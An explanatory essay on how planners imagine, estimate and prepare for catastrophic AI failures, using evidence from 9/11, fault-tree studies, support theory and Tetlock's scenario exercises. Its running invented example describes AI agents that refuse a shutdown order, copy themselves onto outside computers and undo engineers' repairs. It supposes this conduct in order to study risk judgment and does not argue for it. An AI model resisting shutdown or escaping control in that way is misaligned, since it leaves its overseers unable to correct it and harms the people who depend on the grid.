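# How well people imagine and plan for catastrophic AI failures

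## What it takes to accept an unfamiliar catastrophe as possible

A catastrophic AI failure is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems kill large numbers of people or do lasting damage to a whole society. One much-discussed form is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot promptly stop them. Nothing on that scale has happened, so governments and companies that want to prepare cannot count past cases as they would for floods or air crashes, and must rely on what people can think of and are willing to believe. Psychologists, philosophers, forecasters and the organisers of crisis exercises have each studied part of this problem, though much of the older work concerns other disasters.

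A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe very low may be right. Forecasters disagree about how often low estimates come from judgment and how often from reluctance to take the idea seriously. It helps to separate the steps by which people come to accept an unfamiliar catastrophe as possible before asking where anyone has gone wrong.

### Four steps

In an invented example, an electricity company lets AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, maintain the software that runs its grid. One winter the agents ignore an order to shut down. They have already copied themselves onto computers the company does not own, and they undo the engineers' repairs as fast as the engineers make them. Ten million people spend three weeks without reliable power. For the company's head of emergency planning to be ready for this, four things have to happen beforehand.

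For a planner at a power company that uses AI agents, accepting that the agents could bring down the grid takes four steps. First, the possibility has to come to mind. If a colleague asks her what could cause a blackout, she may list only ice storms, fuel shortages and foreign hackers. Second, she has to be able to picture it, which requires some idea of how software could keep running after an order to stop and what the engineers would see on their screens that first morning. Third, she gives it a probability, as a number or a word such as "remote". Finally, the company changes its plans, for example by paying for switches that crews can work by hand or by rehearsing how to cut the agents off.

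A planner can fail at any one of these steps and manage the others. One who never thought of disobedient agents may, once somebody mentions them, picture the winter in detail, estimate its probability sensibly and have the switches by spring. Another has heard of the possibility many times and can quote an expert's 5 per cent for it, but she imagines a robot from a film and plans for that. A third pictures everything correctly but estimates a probability that is a hundred times too high or too low. A fourth may believe there is a one-in-twenty chance, describe the first morning hour by hour, and change nothing because the budget closed in June. The steps don't have to come in order, either. A company that buys manual switches because of ice storms has some protection against its own agents, even though nobody there ever considered that the agents might disobey.

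### Where "failure of imagination" comes from

The inquiry into the al-Qaeda attacks of 11 September 2001 popularized the phrase "failure of imagination". The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the most important failure "was one of imagination". Its chairman, Thomas Kean, used nearly the same words in public, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *9/11 Report Assails Failures*.

People had thought of using aircraft as weapons before the 9/11 attacks, although the phrase "failure of imagination" suggests otherwise. The 9/11 Commission's chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* calls the possibility "imaginable, and imagined". Two years earlier, the staff of a congressional inquiry into the attacks had listed twelve pieces of intelligence about aircraft as weapons, dating from December 1994 to August 2001. Algerian hijackers had threatened to crash a French airliner into the Eiffel Tower. A police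 raid in Manila had turned up a plan to fly a plane into the headquarters of the Central Intelligence Agency. In August 1998, a report reached Washington that a group meant to fly a plane loaded with explosives into the World Trade Center.

Not everyone thought of suicide hijacking before the September 11 attacks. A 1996 commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore consulted experts inside and outside government, but its report concentrated on bombs in aircraft and did not mention suicide hijacking. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, did worry about the danger from aircraft, and he later told the 9/11 Commission that his concern came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. Even he imagined a smaller attack. A week before September 11, he urged the national security adviser to imagine the day after a strike that had killed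 "hundreds" of Americans.

Officials who estimated the probability of such an attack judged it low. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide hijacking among a few main scenarios but thought it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. The agency had already judged the plot in the 1998 World Trade Center report highly unlikely, partly because it expected radar and air defences to detect a plane from abroad. Military planners dropped a proposed exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, partly because they thought it too unrealistic. The economist Thomas Schelling had described this habit forty years before in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor (excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He wrote that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".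 A contingency they have not considered seriously looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and do not consider it seriously.

The plainest failures came at the last step. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it at Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the President's authorisation to shoot, and no mechanism existed for requesting it. The meeting ended without a solution. That December the CIA director, George Tenet, told his deputies "We are at war" and said he wanted no people or resources spared. But by the Joint Inquiry Staff's count, the CIA's counterterrorism centre had three analysts working full time on Osama bin Laden's network in 1999 and five by 2001, and the analytic unit at the headquarters of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had one. Airlines did not change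 their cockpit doors. The government had spent decades after Pearl Harbor developing methods for anticipating surprise attacks, but the 9/11 Commission found that officials had barely tried them on this kind of attack.

"Failure of imagination" can mean either that a possibility never comes to mind or that somebody raises it and nobody treats it as real enough to act on. The failures in the 9/11 record are mostly of the second kind.

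The twelve warnings were also collected after the September 11 attacks, and they are much clearer in a list than they were among the other intelligence reports. Clarke testified that a warning of suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, probably hundreds of thousands. Some of the twelve were poor; the CIA thought that one, about an Iraqi unit of suicide pilots, was probably disinformation. The FAA's judgment that such an attack was "unlikely" could have been a fair reading of the evidence in 1999, even though the attack later happened. The stronger criticism is that the intelligence agencies never assessed how likely such an attack was, and that so few analysts worked on the war Tenet had declared on al Qaeda.

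### Imaginative resistance

The philosophical term "imaginative resistance" is narrower than it sounds. It means being unable or unwilling to imagine what a story asks one to accept. The idea goes back to David Hume, who observed in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) that readers easily go along with the mistaken factual opinions of old authors, but need "a very violent effort" to share an author's approval of conduct they think wicked. In the standard modern example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, a narrator states that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, because it was a girl. Readers who readily accept flying cars and talking mice in fiction will not accept this claim even as true within the story, and take it as the narrator's opinion.

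Philosophers disagree about why readers balk at imagining that a wrong act is right. Some hold that readers cannot imagine it, because whether an act is right depends on the facts, and nobody can hold those facts fixed while imagining the opposite verdict. Tamar Szabó Gendler argued in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000) that readers mostly can imagine it but will not. In her account, people bring ideas from fiction into their view of the real world, and they refuse when a story seems to push a moral outlook they do not want to adopt.

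Readers who find rogue grid agents far-fetched usually have no trouble accepting them in a story, whereas readers who reject the claim about Giselda reject it even within the story. Those who doubt the grid scenario deny that it could happen to their own electricity company. They have pictured it and given it a low probability. Most scepticism about AI catastrophe is therefore a disagreement about facts, and calling it imaginative resistance in Hume's sense wrongly makes it sound like a mental block.

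Still, strange facts can be hard to imagine too. Kim, Kneer and Stuart tested this in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance* in 2019 with 845 Americans, each of whom read one short fictional claim. Some claims were factual, and others were value judgments about morals, humour or beauty, such as the claim that a canvas painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches was one of the most beautiful works ever made. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how weird the claim was (unusual, surprising, far from our world), how hard it was to imagine, and whether they would accept it as true in the story. Weirdness explained 27 per cent of the variation in how hard the claims were to imagine, and the type of claim explained only another 1.9 percentage points. Weirdness explained 6.1 per cent of the variation in whether participants accepted the claims as true in the story, and the type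 of claim explained another 13.2 points.

If that holds for disaster scenarios, people may struggle to picture rogue grid agents just because the agents are strange, even without any moral objection. The study is weak evidence for this, because none of its stories was about a catastrophe. Every participant also rated weirdness first, so someone who had just called a claim bizarre may have felt they had to call it hard to imagine too.

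### A measure for each step

The best way to test whether a possibility occurs to people is to ask an open question. A researcher can ask what could go wrong with AI on the power grid, without suggesting any answers, and see whether people mention agents that disobey. A checklist that includes "agents refuse to shut down" can't test this because it gives people the idea.

How well people can picture a catastrophe is harder to measure. Researchers can ask how difficult a scenario is to imagine, as Kim and colleagues did, or use a closeness scale, which records how near and relevant a risk feels to a person's own life. Closeness is separate from likelihood. Someone who lives next to a substation may feel that a blackout concerns him directly and still think it will never happen. Closeness is also only a rough sign of picturing, since people can vividly imagine something that feels remote.

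For the third step, researchers ask people for a probability. The question needs a date and an event that anyone could recognise, such as AI agents causing a blackout before 2035 that lasts more than a week and that their operators cannot stop within a day. Ratings from "very unlikely" to "very likely" are easier to collect, but two people can mean very different probabilities by the same rating. People also judge an event more likely when a question lists its possible forms one by one than when it names the event as a whole, which psychologists call the unpacking effect.

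Budgets and plans measure the last step. The analyst counts are a good example because anyone can compare them with Tenet's memorandum. But a small budget does not prove disbelief, because the company may think the blackout likely and know of nothing useful to buy.

All of these except the budget depend on what people tell a researcher or host, and people often give the answer they think is wanted, which is called a demand effect. Suppose volunteers read a frightening account of the grid failure and then raise their estimate from 2 per cent to 8. They may have changed their minds, or they may have worked out what the study was for. Researchers can hide the purpose, give a comparison group something else to read, or ask again some weeks later, but none of these removes the problem entirely. Crisis exercises are more prone to demand effects because the host is in the room. Clarke meant his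 1998 exercise to show that the air defences around Washington were inadequate, and the officials present may well have known it. But they admitted that a particular procedure did not exist, which anyone could check the next day. An exercise that uncovers a missing procedure is therefore better evidence than one after which the players say they are more worried.

Probability estimates are also hard to check. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10 per cent to each of two hundred events, about twenty should occur. A single event provides almost no evidence of calibration. An FBI official told the Joint Inquiry Staff that, based on the intelligence he saw in 2001, he had thought it "98 percent" probable that the coming attack would be overseas. He was wrong, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster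 would be wrong about one time in fifty at that level of confidence, and nobody has the other forecasts needed to judge his calibration.

There is no past outcome against which to check forecasts of the AI blackout. Suppose one planner gives it a 1 per cent chance over the next ten years and a more cautious planner gives it 10 per cent. If no blackout happens, the first planner had given that result a 99 per cent chance and the cautious one 90, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.1 to 1, which is very weak. If the blackout happens, the evidence favours the cautious planner by 10 to 1, but it comes too late to help. Researchers can score both planners on questions that resolve sooner, such as how AI systems will do on a test next year, and trust the better forecaster more. This is sensible, but skill at such questions may not carry over to an event without precedent.

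### Too little acceptance and too much

With no score to check their estimates against, people can underestimate or overestimate a catastrophe's likelihood for a long time. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper on AI scenarios in security planning, describes both errors. Planners round small probabilities down to zero, as the FAA did when it dismissed the aircraft plot. But a frightening scenario can also make people stop attending to probability at all, and added detail can make a story seem more likely than one of the events it contains, an error called the conjunction fallacy. According to the paper, 90 per cent of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, a highly unlikely way for a war to start. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping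 missiles on hair-trigger alert, which raised the chance of an accidental launch.

One proposed rule is to keep scenarios close to existing technology and to what organisations can really do. This would have excluded a good deal of nonsense. In 2020, it would also have excluded any scenario that relied on machine-learning methods that did not yet exist, leaving planners who followed it unready for much of what AI systems have done since.

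People can take a possible catastrophe too seriously even when they estimate its probability accurately. Montgomery and Nelson cite the "one percent doctrine" behind the American alarm over Iraqi weapons, under which officials were to treat a 1 per cent chance of a threat as a certainty. The 1 per cent might have been an accurate estimate. Similarly, the electricity company could judge the risk from its agents accurately, yet spend its whole emergency budget on them and have nothing left for the ice storms.

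## The 1978 fault tree experiments on missing possibilities

The same habit of judgment can make people overestimate the dangers on a list and underestimate the ones missing from it. The best-known evidence comes from 1970s experiments about cars that would not start.

Engineers often estimate how frequently a complicated system will fail by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure, such as a melted reactor core, and branches into its possible causes. They have to decide which branches to draw, and can easily miss one. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. An engineer who treated the five systems as independent would have thought it almost impossible to lose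 them all at once.

### Cars that would not start

Two years earlier, the same three psychologists, who worked at the research group Decision Research in Oregon, had tested whether people notice when a fault tree has branches missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused, and their answers had to add up to 100.

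Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions told everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. Removing a branch from the diagram does not change why cars fail, so students who saw a shortened tree should have put the failures from the missing branches under "all other problems", but most of those failures did not appear there. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

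| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches missing | "All other problems", expected | "All other problems", actual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Each expected figure is the sum of what people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". Students with the full tree put "all other problems" at 7.8 per cent. In the first row, that share should have risen sixfold, but it less than doubled. The rest of the expected increase went to the branches still shown, with the battery's share rising from 26 to 43 per cent and the fuel system's from 19 to 31.

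Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. On the same shortened tree, the mechanics' estimate for "all other problems" rose by about 40 per cent of the amount it should have, and the students' by about 16 per cent. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the difference could easily be chance. Ignorance doesn't explain the mechanics' result, because those who saw the full tree blamed the ignition for a quarter of all failures. Mechanics know that ignitions fail, but they didn't give that knowledge its full weight when the diagram left ignition out.

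A follow-up study found the same thing. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree rated a starting failure from any cause as less likely than people who saw the full tree did. This second result matters more for planning, because a planner working from an incomplete diagram may judge the whole system safer than she would with a complete one. Fischhoff and colleagues could also raise estimates by presenting one branch as two, which led people to give it more importance in total.

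The experiments show that people's answers depended on how the diagram was drawn. The researchers compared the groups with each other and not with repair records, so the results don't show which group was right about cars.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an explanation for both the missing-branch and split-branch results. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give two descriptions of the same event different probabilities, whereas in ordinary probability theory an event has the same probability however it is described.

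Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state the theory in two lines. Take two descriptions, A and B, exactly one of which is true. The support for A, written s(A), is how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging. It may rest on statistics, on a resemblance, or on how easily examples come to mind. The judged probability that A is true and B is not is then

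P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The other line concerns descriptions that spell out their parts. If H is an event and H1 and H2 are the two forms it can take, then

s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2).

The unpacking effect can be stated as an inequality. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" describe the same thing, but the longer description has at least as much support as the shorter one. When the two parts are judged separately, their support adds up to at least as much as that of the longer description. Koehler and colleagues suggest that listing the parts may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or draw their attention to ones they already knew.

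Suppose a planner is estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050. For her, to use invented numbers, "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 475 and "an AI catastrophe", named as a whole, has 15. Her estimate is 15/490, or about 3 per cent.

A colleague now asks her about the same event, split into three kinds: AI systems that resist being shut down (support 10), people who use AI as a weapon (6), and any other AI catastrophe (4). By the inequality, the support for the whole list is between 15 and 20. If it equals the sum of the three parts, her estimate becomes 20/495, about 4 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

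Then the colleague mentions accidents with AI-controlled weapons. These already belonged under "any other AI catastrophe", but when listed separately they get a support of 6, and the rest of "any other" gets 3. The total is now 25, so the estimate is 25/500, or 5 per cent.

The planner also divides the risk differently when the list is longer. With three lines, she would expect 50 per cent of AI catastrophes to involve systems that resist shutdown, 30 per cent to involve people using AI as a weapon, and 20 per cent to be of some other kind. With four lines, she gives weapon accidents 24 per cent and "any other" 12, so the kinds that used to get 20 per cent now get 36. Shutdown resistance drops to 40. Compared with the longer list, the shorter one gave too little to the unnamed kinds and too much to the named ones. Both errors arise because she gave "any other" a support of 4, although its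 parts have a support of 9 when she considers them separately. The formula divides by the total, so the share missing from the unnamed kinds goes to the named ones, as it did when the students judged the car's faults.

The planner cannot use the theory to decide which of her estimates to trust. The colleague's questions made a bad estimate worse if the true chance is 1 per cent, but they helped if it is 10 per cent. Even the longest list, though, leaves out the kinds of AI catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

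Evidence can further raise the probabilities people give to named possibilities. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people at Stanford University to guess which of four social sciences a student was majoring in, given one course the student had taken. Participants estimated the probability of each subject separately, and only seven gave probabilities that added up to 100 per cent or less. The totals were higher when the course suited any social scientist, as statistics and Western civilisation do, than when it was physics or French literature. Similarly, one alarming news story might raise a reader's estimate of every kind of AI failure it resembles, even though those kinds cannot all be the main danger.

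### Doctors and search planners

Doctors also underestimate possibilities that a list leaves out. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them divided 100 per cent between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50 per cent, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. Gastroenteritis got 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long one. *Medicine in words and numbers* found a similar pattern whether people answered in numbers or in words.

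Redelmeier and colleagues then asked 52 expert physicians about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years, and the four average probabilities added up to 164 per cent rather than 100. The physicians would have known that a patient might live for five years, so the likelier cause is that each concentrated on the outcome in the question. Political experts' totals were also too high in scenario exercises run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

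Naming possibilities also changed what people said they would do. The researchers described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and told them all that many diagnoses were possible. Twenty per cent wanted a brain scan when the description gave sinusitis as the only example, and 32 per cent did when it added four more serious examples.

Underestimating the chance that a lost hiker or hunter has left the search area can be dangerous. Search planners divide a map into segments and give each a probability, with one more for the "rest of the world" outside the area. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) reports that searches most often take too long because the person has left the area and the planners are slow to look beyond it. Hill gave 32 experienced search planners a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. Those who went through five ways the hunter could have left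 the area raised their average estimate that he was outside it from 19 to 22 per cent. Those who went through the segments inside the area lowered theirs from 16 to 14 per cent. The difference was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 showed an unpacking effect. Planners who had worked on many searches were no less prone to it.

### Other explanations and mixed results

People in the car experiment may have given "all other problems" too little probability for reasons unrelated to support. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three possible reasons: the missing causes do not come to mind, the branches are ambiguous, or people trust whoever drew the tree. A student with no starting-system branch might have counted a dead starter motor as a battery problem. It is hard to count another diagnosis as appendicitis or ectopic pregnancy,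 so ambiguity is a poor explanation of the doctors' answers. Trust is harder to rule out. A doctor could reasonably assume that an examiner who names two diagnoses thinks they are the most likely, and a reader could assume the same of an official list of AI risks. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that trust may contribute, but they had told the heart-attack doctors that colleagues were judging other outcomes, and the probabilities still added up to 164%.

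Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain the inflated totals by random error alone. In their model, people judge how common something is by recalling cases, and they miscount some of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they miscount one case in twenty in either direction. An event that makes up 10 per cent of cases will seem to make up 14, because people wrongly count more of the other cases as the event than they miss cases of the event itself. If that event is split into three equally common kinds, each will seem to make up 8 per cent, for a total of 24. The estimates for an event and its opposite will still add up to 100. This matches another of Redelmeier's results, in which one group of medical students put the heart-attack patient's chance of leaving hospital alive at 78 per cent and another put his chance of dying there at 21.

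A third account is that people start by dividing the probability equally among the possibilities they have in mind. Asked for the probability that the hottest day next week will be Sunday, a person with no forecast may think of seven days and start from one in seven. Asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day, the same person may think of yes and no and start from a half. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported this in 2003. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of their studies with 603 Americans and judged the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than in the original. The effect was not consistent for one question, or in the study where people chose between two options with a chance of a real reward. So the wording of a question may change people's stated estimates of a risk more reliably than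 their decisions about it, although the medical students did change their minds about the scan.

People's tendency to give each branch an equal share explains the split-branch result very well, since two branches get two shares, but it doesn't explain the results for missing branches. Equal shares and random error both pull estimates towards an even split, which is 25 per cent each for a tree with four branches. All three groups with a shortened tree put "all other problems" below 25 per cent, when the full tree implied 44 per cent or more. Something else must have held the figure down, and a good candidate is that people give too little weight to possibilities that aren't named, as support theory proposes.

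Support theory predicts that naming examples of an event will not make people judge it less likely, but this does not always hold. In a 2004 experiment described in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009), people judged death from disease less likely when the question named pneumonia, an unlikely cause, alongside other diseases than when it simply said "disease". If people judge AI risks the same way, a list that opens with a far-fetched scenario could lower their estimate of the overall risk.

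Small probabilities can also mislead people who did not make the estimates themselves. In the experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, people who saw several separate small probabilities thought the outcome less likely than people who saw the total. Most of those shown the separate figures were unaware of the total, and a visual aid reduced the effect without removing it. A government report that gives five kinds of AI catastrophe a 1 per cent chance each might therefore worry its readers less than one that gives a total of 5 per cent, even if making the list had raised the officials' own estimates.

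## Tetlock's scenario exercises with political experts

Governments have used scenarios since the 1950s, and companies since the late 1960s, to think about decisions whose effects last for decades. In a scenario exercise, people write or read several detailed stories about how the future could go and work out what each would mean for their plans. Consultants sell these exercises partly as a way to reduce overconfidence, since a manager who has thought hard about four futures should be less sure of the one she expected. Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The exercises made the experts more open-minded, but also made their probabilities incoherent.

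### Foxes and hedgehogs

Most of the book describes a long study in which Tetlock compared about 28,000 predictions from some 280 experts on politics and economics with what happened. The average expert barely beat random guessing. Experts overestimated the probability of change, and specialists did so more than well-informed professionals from other fields, whom Tetlock calls dilettantes.

How experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they believed. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain events by one big idea and defend it stubbornly. Foxes draw on many ideas, look for flaws in their own and hedge their predictions, and they forecast better than hedgehogs over both short and long periods. Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should change a probability, can be used to calculate how much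 confidence an expert should lose in a theory when its forecast fails. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes lowered their confidence by 59 per cent of that amount on average, and hedgehogs by only 19 per cent.

It therefore seems that scenario exercises should help hedgehogs most. The exercises make someone with one big idea spend a few hours on futures that the idea leaves out, which should lead them to think a little more like a fox.

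### Canada and Japan

Tetlock asked experts for the probabilities of several possible futures for Canada, where Quebec might have left the federation, and for the Japanese economy. He then had them imagine in detail how such futures could come about, and compared their probabilities before and after. The probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, because the futures covered every possibility and only one could happen. Beforehand they added up to about that, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's description of Tetlock's chapter on Econlib (2006).

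Tetlock explains that an expert starts with a vague abstraction, such as the break-up of Canada, and turns it into particular stories. Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, and Alberta looks towards the United States. Each story is vivid and plausible, and "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Support theory makes a similar prediction, since people usually find more support for an event when they hear the specific forms it could take.

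The effect grew as the scenarios became more detailed, and it was larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. It was also larger for specialists than for dilettantes and for foxes than for hedgehogs, so it misled foxes working on their own subject the most. A specialist on Canada probably knows enough about each province to make any break-up of the country sound convincing. Foxes are used to taking opposing arguments seriously, so they will follow the story to its end, whereas hedgehogs tend to dismiss it as whimsical at the start.

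When the experts had to reconcile probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes tended to move towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise. In an invented example, two experts both begin by giving a united Canada 70 per cent, the departure of Quebec alone 20 and a wider break-up 10. After reading the scenarios, they give 60, 50 and 48, which add up to 158. The hedgehog goes back to 70, 20 and 10, while the fox scales the new figures down to add up to 100, giving about 38, 32 and 30.

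Canada stayed united, so the hedgehog in this example did better. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome (1 for the future that came true, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The hedgehog scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14 and the fox about 0.58. Tetlock's real experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and the foxes' accuracy fell most.

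LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, and it covers only two countries. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by 50.6 per cent to 49.4, so an expert who raised the chance of secession was not being foolish. The totals are firmer evidence, because probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are wrong whatever Canada did next. But the totals don't show which probabilities were too high, and probabilities that add up to 100 per cent can still be badly wrong.

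Caplan concludes from the chapter that people can easily become too open-minded, and that scoffing saved the hedgehogs from embarrassment. Scoffing did help them in this exercise, but foxes were the better forecasters over the whole study, and a hedgehog would have scoffed just as readily at a scenario that was about to come true.

Experts tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and hedgehogs do this more than foxes. Tetlock did find that scenario exercises could partly correct these memories by taking experts back through past conditions. When the exercises asked them to imagine alternative histories, however, the probabilities they gave again added up to well over 100 per cent, and the foxes were again the most incoherent. Tetlock concluded that too much open-mindedness leads to credulity and confusion, and that experts have to monitor their own reasoning as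 they move between a firm theory and new possibilities. He did not think scenarios were a reliable remedy for narrow thinking, partly because the people who thought most narrowly resisted them.

### Imagining an event

Briefly imagining an event can make people judge it more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reported two experiments, the first with 97 American undergraduates shortly before the 1976 presidential election. Students who had imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning were more likely to predict that candidate's victory.

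In earlier experiments, people who explained how an event might happen judged it more likely, and researchers attributed the higher estimates to the causes people had thought up. Carroll proposed that imagining an event is enough to raise the estimate, because it makes the event come to mind more easily, and people judge likelihood partly by how easily an event comes to mind (the availability heuristic). Tetlock's experts both imagined events and worked out causes for them, so we can't tell from his totals which did more to raise their estimates.

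A student who has just spent several minutes imagining a Carter victory may also guess what the researcher hopes to hear. A 1982 study by Gregory and colleagues is harder to dismiss as a demand effect. Homeowners who were asked to imagine watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when a company offered it, and few people would pay for a subscription just to please a psychologist. But the exercise may have made them want the service without making them think they were more likely to buy it.

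One recent test used an AI crisis, but it is very small. A researcher of AI arms races recruited 42 people from a chat channel for readers of LessWrong, an internet forum that often discusses AI risk. About half first imagined being the President of the United States and learning that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly and would soon control China's military. They had to decide whether to order a strike, and 38 per cent did. All 42 then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries in the next hundred years. People who had read the scenario put the chance of a joint pause in AI development at 19 per cent, against 13 per cent in the comparison group, and the chance of a ban on AI-designed biological and chemical weapons at 48 per cent, against 39 per cent.

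With about twenty people in each group, a few unusual answers could account for much of this. The effect also differs from Carroll's. The participants imagined a confrontation and then raised their estimates of cooperation, perhaps because they thought a scare would push governments to negotiate. Nobody asked them how likely the confrontation itself was.

### A likely cause for an unlikely event

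The exercises in Canada's future produced stories with causes in them, and a cause can make an event seem more likely than it does alone. This breaks a basic rule of probability. If A and B are two events, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last term is a probability, so it is never more than 1, and therefore

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The same holds for B. A scenario in which Russia invades Poland and the United States breaks off relations with Moscow already includes the break in relations, so it can't be more likely than a break in relations for any reason.

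*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested whether forecasters follow the conjunction rule. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance of an event in 1983, and another estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. In April, they had asked 245 Canadian students a similar question about a flood.

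| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Cause added | Estimate for the event and the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes the flood | 3.1% |

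The figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average. The forecasters thought an invasion and a diplomatic break together were more than three times as likely as a break with or without an invasion. The real inconsistency is larger, because some breaks could happen without an invasion. If the forecasters believed that half of them would, they should have given the combination a probability of at most 0.07 per cent, about a seventh of what they gave it.

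Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, however, so no single person broke the rule. Someone who read about Poland had a reason to expect a diplomatic break that someone in the other group may not have thought of, and could sensibly have given a higher figure. On this reading, the group that saw only the diplomatic break failed to imagine how it might happen, and its 0.14 per cent was too low. The test can't show which group was nearer the truth. Tversky and Kahneman themselves describe the earthquake question as a reminder of how a flood might happen.

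Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, as adding a cause can. Tversky and Kahneman gave 171 students a list of possible findings from a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction. One finding had two versions, and each student saw only one. For half of the students, the possible finding was that he had killed an employee. For the other half, it was that he had killed an employee to keep him from talking to the police. On average, the students who read the motive ranked the killing as more likely, although the motive rules out killings for revenge or any other reason.

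People also break the rule when they see both questions together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because the first group includes it.

Simple changes to the heart attack question made the error much rarer but didn't eliminate it. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 per cent of students made the error, and 11 per cent did when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that the conjunction fallacy and several other biases disappear when questions are about frequencies. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* covers the dispute in detail. Frequency questions are hard to ask about a diplomatic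 crisis or an AI catastrophe that could happen only once.

Scenarios can also push estimates down. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by stories favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan that works, over an equally likely outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan that fails. A company that relies on a smooth story about how it will control its AI agents could underestimate the risk of losing control, because each particular way of losing it seems far-fetched and no single story covers them all.

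### The planners' defence

Scenario planners can reply that they never promised better forecasts, which is what Tetlock tested for. OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, says that scenarios are neither forecasts nor expert predictions, and that the oil company Royal Dutch Shell uses them to make its leaders ask "what if" questions. Planners who have imagined a sudden rise in the oil price can work out their response in advance and decide which early signs to watch for. Some measures will also be useful in every scenario, so a company can take them without deciding which future is likely.

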